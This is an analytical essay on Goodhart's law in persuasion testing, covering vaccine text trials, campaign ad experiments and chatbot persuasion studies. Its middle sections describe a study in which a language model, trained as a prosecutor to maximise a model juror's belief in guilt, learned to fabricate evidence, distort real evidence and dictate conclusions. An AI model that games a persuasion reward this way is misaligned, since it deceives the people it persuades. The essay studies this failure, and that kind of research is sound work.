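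In *Making megastudies more effective*, Bowen, Green and Simmons (2022) show how large the curse can be in practice by reanalysing a trial of text messages about flu vaccination. Two American health systems sent patients one of 19 texts, or none, before a doctor's appointment. The outcome was vaccination, not a stated attitude, but the statistics are the same. About 42% of patients who got no text were vaccinated. The average text raised this by 2.1 percentage points and the best by 4.6, so the best looked more than twice as effective as the average.

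Bowen and colleagues then simulated the trial with 19 people flipping identical coins, each with a 44.1% chance of heads, against a control coin with a 42% chance. Each person flipped about 2,365 times, once for every patient who got a given text. On average, the flipper with the highest share of heads beat the control by 4.0 points, though every flipper's true advantage was 2.1 points. The best text in the real trial beat its control by 4.6 points, which is not much more than the 4.0 in the simulation. The estimate that best predicted held-out data shrank the differences between texts by 85%, which would reduce the winner's lead over the average text from 2.5 points to about 0.4.

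In a much larger trial at Walmart pharmacies, with 680,000 customers and 22 texts, the best-fitting estimate shrank the differences between texts by only 7%. Most of the real variation seems to have come from repetition, since ten of the top 11 texts reminded people on more than one day and ten of the bottom 11 did not. Among the 11 multi-day texts, the estimates again shrank the differences by 72% to 100%. The trial could identify a good schedule, but even the more than 300,000 people who got multi-day texts were hardly enough to distinguish good wording from bad.

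The flu trial also directly tested what looks like bias leverage. The three best texts all told patients that a flu shot had been "reserved for you". Buttenheim, Milkman and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Ownership Text Message Wording and Reminders*, explain that they chose this phrase to create a sense of ownership, invoke reciprocity and make vaccination seem the expected thing to do. They compared it with a nearly identical text saying that flu shots would be available. Of the patients who got the "reserved" text, 34.6% were vaccinated, against 33.2% of those who got the plain one. The 1.4-point difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of almost 4. This comparison was part of the same trial, so it isn't an independent retest of the winner.

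The wording had a clearer effect on what patients said they would do. Both texts asked for a yes or no reply, and 31.5% of patients said yes to the "reserved" text, compared with 26.5% for the plain one. Patients who said yes were far more likely to get vaccinated. If the additional patients who said yes had been like the rest, vaccinations should have risen by about 3 points, twice the rise that Buttenheim and colleagues saw. The shortfall may be due to chance, or the phrase may have led some people to say yes without changing their plans. A campaign that selected texts by their replies would have overestimated this one's effect on vaccination.

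*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports a retest of a COVID-19 message. The researchers used two pre-tests to choose candidates from a larger set. After that, a message based on reciprocity seemed to increase people's intentions to follow public health advice more than a standard message did. When the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions, they found no significant advantage. They suggest that the earlier result was a false positive, or that Americans had made up their minds about the pandemic in the meantime. If it was a false positive, the message did better in the first test by luck, even though the researchers had designed it around a known psychological tendency.

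### How much campaign advertisements differ

Public health texts are short and similar, so choosing among them may make little difference. Political advertisements are a better test because campaigns make them in many styles and test them to choose between them.

In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues analysed 146 experiments that 51 American campaigns commissioned from the testing company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments tested 617 video advertisements for Democratic candidates or against Republican ones, and over 500,000 people took part. Swayable showed each person either an advertisement or an unrelated public service video, such as one about texting while driving, and then asked how likely they were to vote for the candidate. Hewitt and colleagues had the complete archive, so campaigns could not hide their failures.

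They estimated the spread of the true effects by subtracting the variation that sampling noise would produce by itself. On a scale from 0 to 100, the effects on vote choice were:

| Elections | Average effect | Standard deviation of true effects | Average viewers per advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (mostly below presidential level) | 2.3 | 1.4 | 479 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 | 348 |
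| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 717 |

*Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects the first standard deviation in the article's text from 1.5 to 1.4. On average the true effects vary by about half the average effect, so an advertisement 50% better than average is not unusual, though the differences are tiny in absolute terms.

Hewitt and colleagues did not retest individual winners, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how much a winner's lead would shrink in a second test. Suppose viewers' answers have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for party and other background. With 717 viewers, the noise in a presidential advertisement's score would be about 0.75 points, more than twice the spread of the true effects. Only about a sixth of the winner's lead would be real, so the winner of four advertisements, roughly the number in a typical experiment,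 would appear to beat the average by 0.8 points but actually beat it by 0.14.

There is evidence that some of the measured difference between messages is real. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed several studies that had tested policy advertisements twice, six months apart, and the advertisements that did better in the first test also tended to do better in the second. Small gains can be worth a lot to a campaign. In their simulations, a campaign with $5 million for advertising and testing gained about 15,000 votes by testing, on top of the roughly 25,000 it would have won otherwise. A campaign with $1 million gained about 1,600 on top of 5,000. These campaigns spent between 10% and 13% of their budgets on tests. The simulations assume that when people see advertisements outside a survey, the differences between them shrink in the same proportion as their average effect. Hewitt and colleagues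 know of no test of that assumption.

The standard deviation of the true effects limits how much bias selection can add, because b can't exceed it if G and B are independent. In the worst case, the presidential advertisements differ only in how well they exploit biases. Choosing the best of a hundred with unlimited viewers would then add about 0.8 points of bias to an average effect of 0.8. For the 2018 advertisements, the limit is about 3.6 points, which is more worrying. The average effect may also consist largely of bias, but that bias did not come from selecting among the advertisements.

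Hewitt and colleagues also looked for features that the better advertisements shared. Research assistants coded each advertisement for features such as tone, messenger, and whether it cited facts, tried to provoke anger or enthusiasm, or used name-calling or testimonials. Only "pushiness", which the assistants barely agreed on when coding, had a consistent and statistically significant association with success in 39 sets of comparisons across elections. Pushy advertisements improved opinions of the candidate more in both sets of 2020 races, but they did not reliably win more votes.

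Together, the main features explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election. Hewitt and colleagues regard this as too little to matter. That seems a bit harsh for 39%, but the features that predicted success in one election often failed to do so in the next. Professional judgement does not seem to make up for this. AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* reports a survey experiment with 172 political messages in which practitioners predicted the results no better than ordinary people did.

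If name-calling or appeals to anger reliably raised scores, winning advertisements would contain more and more of them. There is little sign of that in the archive, though this doesn't rule out bias leverage that the coders had no label for, such as the order of an advertisement's facts. For a campaign that keeps the best of a handful of such advertisements, the main risk is that the winner is no better than the others. Regressional Goodhart gives much stronger grounds for expecting the winner to score lower on retest than for expecting it to be manipulative. Selection favours manipulation only to the extent that the candidates differ in bias leverage.

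### Why the top scorer is still the best bet

The model shows why *Goodhart Taxonomy* still recommends the top scorer. Expected reasons rise linearly with the score, by 0.29 points per point in the first example. A department that distrusts the top scorer and prints the runner-up gets about 1.15 points of extra reasons instead of 1.3, and its bias falls only in the same proportion. Berman and colleagues likewise found in simulations that picking the top scorer by uncorrected score did best at minimising regret, even though that score was often a poor forecast.

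The advice to choose by score still holds if the department somewhat dislikes bias. Suppose it would give up c points of reasons to avoid one point of bias leverage. A higher-scoring message is still better on average as long as c is less than g²/b², which is 4 here. The department should therefore stop choosing by score only if it considers a point of bias more than four times as bad as a point of reasons is good.

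The advice depends on testing every draft equally well. One draft might score 5 points above average in a small test where the noise has a standard deviation of 3, while another scores 3 points above average in a large test where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. With the same spreads of reasons and bias as before, the expected extra reasons are about 0.5 points for the first draft and 2.0 for the second. The second draft is the better choice despite its lower score, because less of its lead comes from noise.

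A department that already has a good leaflet needs to know how large the improvement is, since reprinting costs money. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing with one proxy and estimating the true value with another whose error is independent. In a test on new readers, the winner's lead should fall from 4.7 points to about 1.7. The 0.3 points of bias remain, because the new readers have the same weaknesses as the old ones. A retest therefore gives a fair estimate of how persuasive the leaflet is, but not of how good its reasons are.

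### One draft with a strong trick

All of this assumes that bias leverage follows a bell curve, with many drafts a little above or below average. It might instead be concentrated in a few drafts. If 99 of the hundred drafts have no bias leverage and one contains a trick that adds 5 points, the standard deviation of B across the drafts is still 0.5. But the draft with the trick now wins about 60% of the time, and the winner's expected bias is about 3 points instead of 0.3.

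Larger samples make this worse. With nine times as many readers, the draft with the trick wins about 96% of the time, because fewer of the other drafts beat it by chance. Manheim and Garrabrant would class this as a form of extremal Goodhart because bias leverage no longer follows a bell curve. A test on ten drafts would miss the trick nine times out of ten, and the department would conclude that its drafts hardly differed in bias.

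## Extremal: a model trained to win over jurors from fixed evidence

A draft with a hidden trick wins because its rivals lack the trick. Extremal Goodhart can also arise when every draft has the same options and the chooser keeps selecting for more persuasive ones. Any conclusion has a limited number of good reasons behind it, and the best few account for most of their persuasive effect, but the supply of inventions and exaggerations may be unlimited.

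### When the good reasons run out

Suppose the health department stops choosing among finished drafts and instead uses a program that builds a leaflet one item at a time, always adding whatever will raise agreement most. The program has a list of sound items, ordered from most to least persuasive. The k-th item adds 2 × 0.8^(k−1) points, so the first adds 2 points, the second 1.6 and the third 1.28. An unsound claim, such as an invented statistic, always adds 0.5. The seventh sound item adds 0.52 points and the eighth 0.42, so the program adds unsound claims from the eighth item onwards.

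| Items in the leaflet | Sound | Unsound | Attitude change | Attitude change with sound items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 12 | 7 | 5 | 10.4 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 7 | 13 | 14.4 | 9.9 |

A department that had tested only leaflets of up to seven items would have found that every point of attitude change came from a good reason. After the seventh item, the leaflet keeps adding points of attitude change but no more good reasons. If each invented item does harm equal to the attitude change it adds, the 20-item leaflet is worth 7.9 − 6.5 = 1.4 points, which is less than the first sound item alone.

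The program also starts inventing items when readers are reluctant. Someone who needs 6 points of persuading gets five sound items, while someone who needs 10 gets seven sound items and five invented ones. No honest leaflet could persuade the second reader, however long it was, because the sound items can never add up to 10 points.

This example depends on an unsound claim adding only 0.5 points. If it added 2.5, the program would use it from the start, and attitude change would not track good reasons at any range of scores. Attitude change would then be a bad proxy, but this would not be an extremal failure, because no relation would have broken down. If an experiment does show an extremal failure, good reasons should come first, and other methods should take over as the pressure rises. The example also assumes that the thirteenth invention works as well as the first, which is doubtful because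 readers may become suspicious.

### Why the size of rare errors matters

Choosing among finished drafts can cause the same problem, depending on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the model in which M is G plus an independent error, and analyse what happens as the chooser keeps a smaller and smaller top fraction. If G and the error both follow bell curves, the correlation between M and G among the top scorers falls towards zero, but extremely slowly.

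The results get worse when the goal has a maximum, as it does when there are no more reasons to give. Suppose the goal G is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the error follows an exponential distribution. Drafts that reach the cutoff then overshoot it by the same average amount, whether they needed a large error or a small one. Above a certain cutoff, a higher score is therefore no further evidence of a higher G. The expected goal stops rising but doesn't fall, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call weak Goodhart.

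A power law makes huge errors much more common. With a power-law error, drafts that depended more on error also overshoot by more. Among drafts that reach a high cutoff m, those of quality g have an expected score of

m + (m − g) / (β − 2)

where a smaller β means more frequent huge errors. If β is 3.5 and the cutoff is 10, the drafts with the worst possible reasons (g = 0) average 16.7 and those with the best (g = 1) average 16.0. Higher scores now go with worse reasons, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call strong Goodhart. As the chooser becomes more selective, the expected goal first rises and then falls back to that of a draft picked at random.

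A high overall correlation offers little protection. Suppose M and G have a correlation of 0.99. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rules of thumb, if the distributions are bell curves, a chooser could narrow the selection to the top one in 50 billion before the ranking lost most of its value. If the error follows a power law, keeping less than the top 14% might already be counterproductive.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal and redefine the terms. Goodhart's law is *benign* if the correlation fades but the goal still rises to its maximum, *weak* if the goal stays below its maximum, and *strong* only if the goal falls to its minimum. By these definitions, the power-law case above is weak. When the goal and the error follow bell curves, they find that the result is benign if the goal varies more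 than the error, however the two are correlated. The earlier example, in which more frightening drafts tended to have worse reasons, does not meet this condition because the drafts varied more in fright than in the quality of their reasons.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case, large errors occur mainly when the goal is low, and selection drives the goal down to zero. Oddly, it does so faster when huge errors are rarer. With a cutoff ten times the smallest possible error, the goal's expected value is about 1/100 for a power law of shape 3 and about 1/1000 for shape 4. So what sort of message produces huge errors matters as well as how often they occur.

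None of these theorems applies literally to a scale from 0 to 100, where no error can exceed 100 points. They still suggest looking for ways of gaining many points at once that tend to go with poor reasons, such as inventing a confession.

### A prosecutor rewarded only for belief

A complete list of good reasons makes it easier to see whether they run out. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) made such lists by dividing trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into separate items of evidence, using records from 1674 to 1913. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, by researchers at Microsoft and Princeton University, then used 1,221 of these trials, 100 for testing and the rest for training.

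A small language model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, plays the prosecutor and sees the evidence. A larger one, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays the juror and sees only a summary of the case and what the prosecutor writes. In each of three rounds, the prosecutor presents an argument of about 500 words, and the juror replies and gives a probability that the defendant is guilty. A neutral juror starts at 0.5, while a stubborn juror starts at 0.1 and is told to demand overwhelming proof.

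The researchers asked the prosecutor to be honest. They told the juror that the prosecutor might leave out evidence but that everything it revealed was true, so a juror who believes a fabricated claim in this game is following instructions.

The prosecutor was trained with reinforcement learning. It made several attempts at a case, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The reward was the juror's final belief minus its initial belief, plus a small bonus for using the right format, and did not depend on whether the argument was true.

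After 100 training steps, the stubborn juror's average belief shift had risen from 0.49 to 0.86 with Qwen3-4B as prosecutor, and from 0.37 to 0.86 with Qwen3-8B. The largest possible shift was 0.9. The count of fabricated claims mentioned earlier, which rose from about one per game to more than six, includes only specific new facts that appear nowhere in the evidence, such as a named witness, a document or a date, and excludes unjustified inferences from real evidence.

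The researchers also looked for 42 persuasion strategies, of which they classed 11 as misaligned. The number of misaligned strategies per game rose by more than a quarter. Three of them grew most:

- false information, which means fabricated evidence
- misrepresentation, which means distorting a real item of evidence
- belief coercion, which means dictating the juror's conclusion, for example by announcing that the probability of guilt is now over 90%

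The model that played the juror also did this labelling. In a check of 30 games, human reviewers agreed with 95% of its labels for the misaligned strategies. The reviewers saw the model's labels before judging, which may have raised the agreement.

The fabrications were blatant. In one trial, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor invented a note in one defendant's handwriting ("I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell.") and surveillance video from a public house, even though no trial in the collection is later than 1913.

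Training also made both models fabricate substantially more in two games they had not trained on. In one, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, using five features that the house may or may not have. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient about energy levels, using up to five claims, some of them false. Qwen3-8B's count of fabrications more than doubled. A larger prosecutor, Qwen3-14B, also became more misaligned after training on the trials.

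To test whether the prosecutor model could identify its own fabrications as false, the researchers collected claims that it had fabricated before, halfway through and after training, and asked the models whether each one was true. One claim, from an 1804 murder trial that followed a ghost scare in Hammersmith, was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. The researchers sometimes asked directly and sometimes in the middle of the trial, with the model still in its role as prosecutor.

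The models got worse at recognising false claims as training went on, even though the claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false. All the models made more mistakes in the role of prosecutor. The researchers conclude that some of the fabrication is hallucination, in which the model fails to notice that the record doesn't support its claim. A wrong answer could also be a lie, particularly from a model still playing the prosecutor. But training on belief shift can evidently make a model produce false evidence without first making it try to deceive.

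### Did the evidence run out?

The difference between the two jurors fits the extremal reading. After training, the prosecutor fabricated evidence in 73% of games against a neutral juror and in nearly all games against a stubborn one. If the jurors reason by Bayes' rule, raising the neutral juror's probability of guilt from 0.5 to 0.96 takes evidence that is 24 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if innocent. Raising the stubborn juror's from 0.1 to 0.96 takes evidence that is 216 times as likely. A fixed set of true evidence will fall short of the higher ratio more often.

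The order of events in the published examples also fits this explanation, since the prosecutor used the helpful evidence before inventing more. In a forgery trial, Qwen3-8B used all seven listed items of evidence in its first argument. By the third round the juror's belief was already 0.92, and the prosecutor added a forensic examiner, bank records and a sworn confession, all invented. In the trial over the sailor's bag, the first argument used five of the seven items. The other two were of little help to the prosecution; one was a statement by a defendant's wife that she had moved the bag herself. The note and the video came in the next round. These are two hand-picked games, so a better test would count fabrications by round and compare trials with much and little usable evidence.

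The stubborn juror started with a lower belief, but its demands for proof may also explain the effect of stubbornness. It was instructed to discount circumstantial points and demand decisive, corroborated proof, and it repeated these demands in its replies. In the trial over the bag, the juror complained after the first round that there was no eyewitness and no confession, and the prosecutor promptly invented a confession. A juror with the same low starting belief but no such demands might have led the prosecutor to invent less.

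The strongest evidence against the extremal reading is that the bad strategies seem to have worked from the start. The researchers analysed 8,800 games against the stubborn juror, apparently played before any persuasion training. They varied the prompt, usually telling the prosecutor to use only one named strategy, and controlled for average differences between trials and between prompts. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with a larger belief shift. Logical appeals also did well.

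In the leaflet example, that would be like finding that unsound claims were about as persuasive as the stronger sound ones. Training would then favour unsound claims from the first step, without any breakdown in the ordinary relation between persuasion and good reasons. Even choosing the highest-scoring of a few attempts made before training would select for fabrication, as regressional Goodhart predicts when a cause of high scores varies among the candidates.

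These correlations don't settle whether the extremal reading is right, though. Even in the leaflet example, an unsound claim always adds something, so leaflets with more of them would score higher at every length if nothing else differed. The extremal reading only requires that the first good reasons add more than unsound claims do. The correlations are a poor test of this, because almost every prosecutor cites evidence, and a strategy that hardly varies between games can't correlate strongly with anything. A direct test would add either one true item or one false one to the same argument and compare the gains.

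The reward has a more basic problem. Cheng and colleagues summarise a theorem by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow about a receiver who updates by Bayes' rule and knows how the sender chooses what to reveal. The receiver's final belief, averaged over everything the sender might reveal, must equal the initial belief. If 10% of defendants are guilty, an honest prosecutor might leave such a juror 50% sure of guilt in a fifth of cases and certain of innocence in the rest, but could never raise the average above 10%. The trained prosecutors raised the average to about 96%.

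That figure doesn't by itself prove that anyone misled the juror, because 10% was the belief the juror was told to start with, not the true share of guilty defendants. Good evidence should raise a starting belief that is too low. But an average of 96% would be accurate only if about 96% of the defendants were guilty. A reward that always increases with belief in guilt, whoever is on trial, still favors more belief after the juror has reached the right answer, so it favors more belief than good reasons support well before anything extreme happens.

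### What it costs to remove the fabrications

The researchers first told the prosecutor which strategies were acceptable, giving it definitions of all 42. Before training, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6% for Qwen3-4B and 14% for Qwen3-8B. They then also trained the prosecutor on clean demonstrations, which were arguments in which the labelling model had found nothing misaligned. With demonstrations from the prosecutor's own games, the reductions were 19% and 27%. With demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, they were 45% and 16%.

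Most of this wore off once training on belief shift began, although the prosecutors that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat cleaner. One prosecutor listed the forbidden strategies in its reasoning, said it would avoid them, and then presented an invented letter as the decisive evidence. The letter, supposedly from the victim's secretary, threatened the defendant, but the prosecutor argued as if the defendant had written it.

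Penalties lasted better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misaligned strategy in a game, so three kinds would cancel the largest possible belief shift. All of these prosecutors also had the written guidance. Over 200 training steps the changes were:

| Demonstrations | Prosecutor | Misaligned strategies per game | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Qwen3-4B | −57% | +27% |
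| None | Qwen3-8B | −55% | +26% |
| From GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3-4B | −72% | +31% |
| From GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3-8B | −61% | +49% |

Without penalties or guidance, belief shift had grown by about 76% for Qwen3-4B and 132% for Qwen3-8B in half as many steps. The starting points differ, so the comparison is rough, but much of the extra persuasion evidently depended on the strategies that the penalty discouraged. Most of the improvement came from less use of coercive strategies. Fabrication and distortion were harder to remove, perhaps partly because the penalty for false information is the same however many false claims the prosecutor makes.

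An additional training objective taught the prosecutor to identify fabrications almost perfectly, but it used about as many misaligned strategies as before. Penalties reduced those strategies without making the prosecutor much better at spotting fabrications. The reward still favoured false claims, and the prosecutor's failure to recognise them, which had looked like a cause of the problem, doesn't seem to sustain it.

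The penalised prosecutors became more persuasive after training. If those gains came from good reasons, then good reasons were still available before training, when the prosecutors were already fabricating about once per game. That would be hard to reconcile with the simple version of the extremal account, in which prosecutors start fabricating only after they have used up the sound items.

But the gains may not have come from good reasons. The researchers' list of acceptable strategies includes framing, anchoring, priming, time pressure and appeals to confirmation bias. Several of these are bias exploitation as defined here, and none would have incurred a penalty. Anchoring was also among the strategies associated with larger belief shifts in the 8,800 games. Bias exploitation could therefore have stayed the same, or even risen, while misaligned strategies fell.

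The bag trial hints at this. A penalised Qwen3-4B, which had also learned from GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations, argued the case without the note or the video and wrote in its reasoning that it would use logical appeal and framing. Its first argument raised the juror's belief in guilt from 0.1 to 0.35. Its second added no new evidence, only repeating with more emphasis the points about the clothes under the bed, the denials, the locked room and the remark on arrest, and the juror moved to 0.82. By Bayes' rule, that increase requires evidence about eight times as likely if the men were guilty as if they were innocent.

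Some of the rise may be legitimate, since the second argument explained how the facts fitted together and why a misunderstanding was unlikely, and a juror may not see at first how much a fact matters. But counting the same facts twice would produce the same rise. Readers make a similar mistake when they stay convinced after learning that ten findings came from one small trial. Giving the juror the first argument twice, word for word, would show how much of the rise repetition alone can produce.

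### A juror that is also a model

The juror's beliefs are numbers that a language model writes down, and people might have reacted differently to the same arguments. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared models with people directly. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView, in which one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. It asked eight models to play the poster and judge whether each reply had changed their view.

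The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, when guessing would have been wrong half the time. Their agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, and they agreed with one another considerably more. This weakens one reassuring result about the prosecutors, that the remedies worked similarly when DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the juror, because two models may depart from human judgement in the same ways.

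The models also differed from people in systematic ways. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded people 42% of the time and the models 24%, though only about 1% of replies did this. Models gave more weight than people did to personal experience and expertise. People were more often persuaded by replies that added something new, whereas models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post.

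In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their beliefs after every message in a conversation with a persuasive model. About half of the people hardly moved. The others moved a lot early on, then drifted partway back. An ordinary language model playing the listener didn't reproduce these patterns well. It moved 7.6 points towards a deliberately naive persuader, while a simulation with an explicit record of the listener's beliefs moved 6.9 points away from it. The best-scoring persuader also depended on which simulated listener they used.

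Some evidence points the other way. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. The statement usually left the verdict unchanged, and for 15 of the models it made verdicts harsher on average. Earlier research on human juries likewise found that many jurors stick to their first impression and that emotional appeals can backfire. But Wu did not test people on the same cases, and the direction of the effect varied by model. On a 15-point severity scale, the statements made Gemini 3 Flash 0.55 points more lenient and Qwen3 0.59 points harsher.

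Cheng and colleagues found that model jurors' verdicts depended on the order of the evidence, even when the jurors were told to follow Bayes' rule. In a separate experiment, they trained some persuaders on jurors who all reasoned by that rule and others on jurors with a mixture of reasoning habits. Persuaders trained on the mixture produced between 2.5% and 12% more belief change, including when the juror was GPT-5-mini. A persuader trained on only one kind of juror probably learns some tactics that work mainly on that kind.

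The fabrications seem likely to work on people too, since someone who has to take the evidence on trust has good reason to convict after hearing of a signed confession. Belief coercion is more doubtful. A model juror that has just read "over 90%" may write down a high number because it has just seen one, which would be closer to a reporting artefact than to a change of mind, and a human juror might resent the instruction. Frightening stories could work better on people than on model jurors. If model jurors respond less to emotion than people do, training on them will reward such stories less than training on people would, and an experiment like this one could miss the kind of bias exploitation that matters most for a vaccine leaflet.

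## Causal: political chatbots told to argue with more facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom argued about politics with chatbots. The chatbots changed attitudes most when the researchers told them to use facts and evidence. Good reasons consist largely of facts, but telling a chatbot to use more of them changes what it writes, so causal Goodhart can arise. Whether it did depends on how the extra facts moved people.

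### From reasons to a number on a scale

Good reasons raise a leaflet's score in several steps:

good reasons → perceived support → attitude → answer on the scale

*Perceived support*, the middle of this chain, is how strong the case looks to the reader. Biases are a second cause of it. The story about the sick child raises perceived support by making a complication look common. It may also frighten readers into agreeing without making the case look any stronger to them. False evidence also affects perceived support, since a reader who trusts a miscopied figure sees support that isn't there.

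Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where an intervention can break the link between goal and proxy. In the mildest case, it acts on a *shared cause* of both. A writer who knows a lot about vaccines finds better reasons and also writes with more assurance, which may itself convince readers. If the health department hires only specialists, its leaflets improve in both reasons and score. But the writers are now equally knowledgeable, so the remaining differences in score come from other things, such as layout or luck. The score becomes a weaker guide to the quality of the reasons, and pushing it higher improves them less.

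Intervening on an *intermediary* is worse. Telling writers to include more figures, as in the earlier example, raises perceived support and the score without changing the reasons. If the figures made every leaflet look equally strong, the scores would carry no information about the reasons.

In *metric manipulation*, someone changes the answer and nothing else in the chain. Reporting artefacts have this effect.

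Bias is an overlooked additional cause of the score. It leads to regressional or extremal failures as long as the department only selects among existing drafts, and to a causal failure when someone changes the bias in a draft. In the earlier example with a hundred drafts, reasons varied twice as much as bias leverage, so the winner gained about four points from reasons for every point from bias. That ratio reflects how the drafts happened to differ, and it doesn't limit a writer who changes only one of the two. For example, a writer who pastes the sick child's story into a finished draft raises its score without adding any reasons.

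A writer can also add a frightening story when none of the hundred drafts contains one. In the usual cobra effect, as Manheim and Garrabrant describe it, an agent rewarded for a high metric finds a cause of that metric that had been constant or unobserved, and changes it.

### Do people just give the answer the researchers want?

A *demand effect* is a distortion in what participants report, caused by their guessing what the researchers expect and supplying it. If demand effects were large, most of the figures on chatbot persuasion would be suspect.

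Experimenter demand effects seem to be small. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five experimental designs from political science with more than 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the researchers hoped to find. This information did not alter the results, and even paying people to answer as the researchers expected did not consistently do so. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately induced demand in 11 standard tasks to see how far it could shift the answers. Their bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, or about 3 points if answers to a political question have a standard deviation of 25 points. In a recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) also conclude that the potential impact is limited.

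A statistics blog post, *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), discusses another explanation for why Mummolo and Peterson found no demand effects. Participants may have barely read the instructions, and so couldn't act on them. If so, the result may not carry over to the chatbot experiments. People there stayed for seven exchanges on average, although two were enough to get paid, so they had presumably noticed which side the chatbot was on.

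In two experiments, some participants were told that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had a chatbot argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard version and by 9.1 when participants knew beforehand that the chatbot would try to change their minds, a difference well within what chance could produce. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which used the persuasion prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, reports that disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion. If people had changed their answers to please, knowing the chatbot's aim should have made them change more. But wanting to please a chatbot differs from wanting to please the researchers who built the survey, so neither experiment rules out demand effects.

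Researchers can also check whether attitude change is real by measuring it again months later, because politeness towards a researcher is unlikely to last that long. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) pitted chatbots against human persuaders and followed up with participants five to ten months later. The chatbots' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable. Some of the attitude change was therefore real, but we can't tell much about the other 11 points, since forgetting may explain most of that drop. In the earlier experiments, between 36% and 42% of one model's effect remained after a month.

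Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured action as well as attitudes by asking people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Prompting the chatbot to argue with information raised support for the petitions by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but signatures rose by about the same amount (12 percentage points with the information prompt and 13 with the others). Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effects on support and on signing were practically uncorrelated.

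The researchers' explanation is that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already had. Facts may well change an opponent's opinion without getting a signature, and a supporter who needs a push to sign doesn't need to hear the case again. So the result doesn't necessarily show that facts change only survey answers.

Demand effects are a bigger problem for comparisons with a control group than for comparisons between two persuasive chatbots. Control participants who talk about trains or pets get no hint of the answer the researchers hope for, but people who hear facts about a policy can guess it about as easily as people who hear stories about it. A few points of the total effect could therefore be reporting artefacts without much affecting which prompt appears most persuasive.

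### Eight prompts and a reward model

The three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used the usual before-and-after design with a control group. Participants spent about nine minutes discussing a political position with one of 19 language models. The positions came from a politically balanced list of 707.

Each model got one of eight prompts at random. One just asked it to be as persuasive as possible. The others asked it to present facts and evidence, to draw out the person's views before arguing (deep canvassing), to tell stories, to show that similar people agreed, to appeal to the person's own moral values (moral reframing), to argue as British parliamentarians do, or to choose freely among all these methods. The prompt to present facts and evidence moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.37 points, and deep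 canvassing and moral reframing did worse than the basic prompt.

The researchers then had a language model pick out every claim that could be fact-checked, 466,769 in total. On a sample, its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.87). Prompts that produced more claims also persuaded more, by about 0.30 points per additional claim. The correlation across prompts was 0.76, but the interval around it is wide (0.05 to 0.99) because each part of the study compared only eight prompts.

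The researchers assigned prompts at random, but a prompt that asks for information probably also changes the tone, the structure and the kind of argument, so the slope of 0.30 isn't the effect of adding one claim to an otherwise identical conversation. Applying the slope to other comparisons in the study shows how much of the difference in persuasion the number of claims accounts for by itself.

Some of these comparisons test selecting replies instead of instructing the chatbot. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift the person's attitude. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies (20 in the last experiment) and sent the one the reward model rated highest.

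| Comparison | Extra claims | Gain predicted at 0.30 per claim | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open Llama models | 1.15 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model, leading commercial models in the last experiment | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Most persuasive configuration against the average | 16.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

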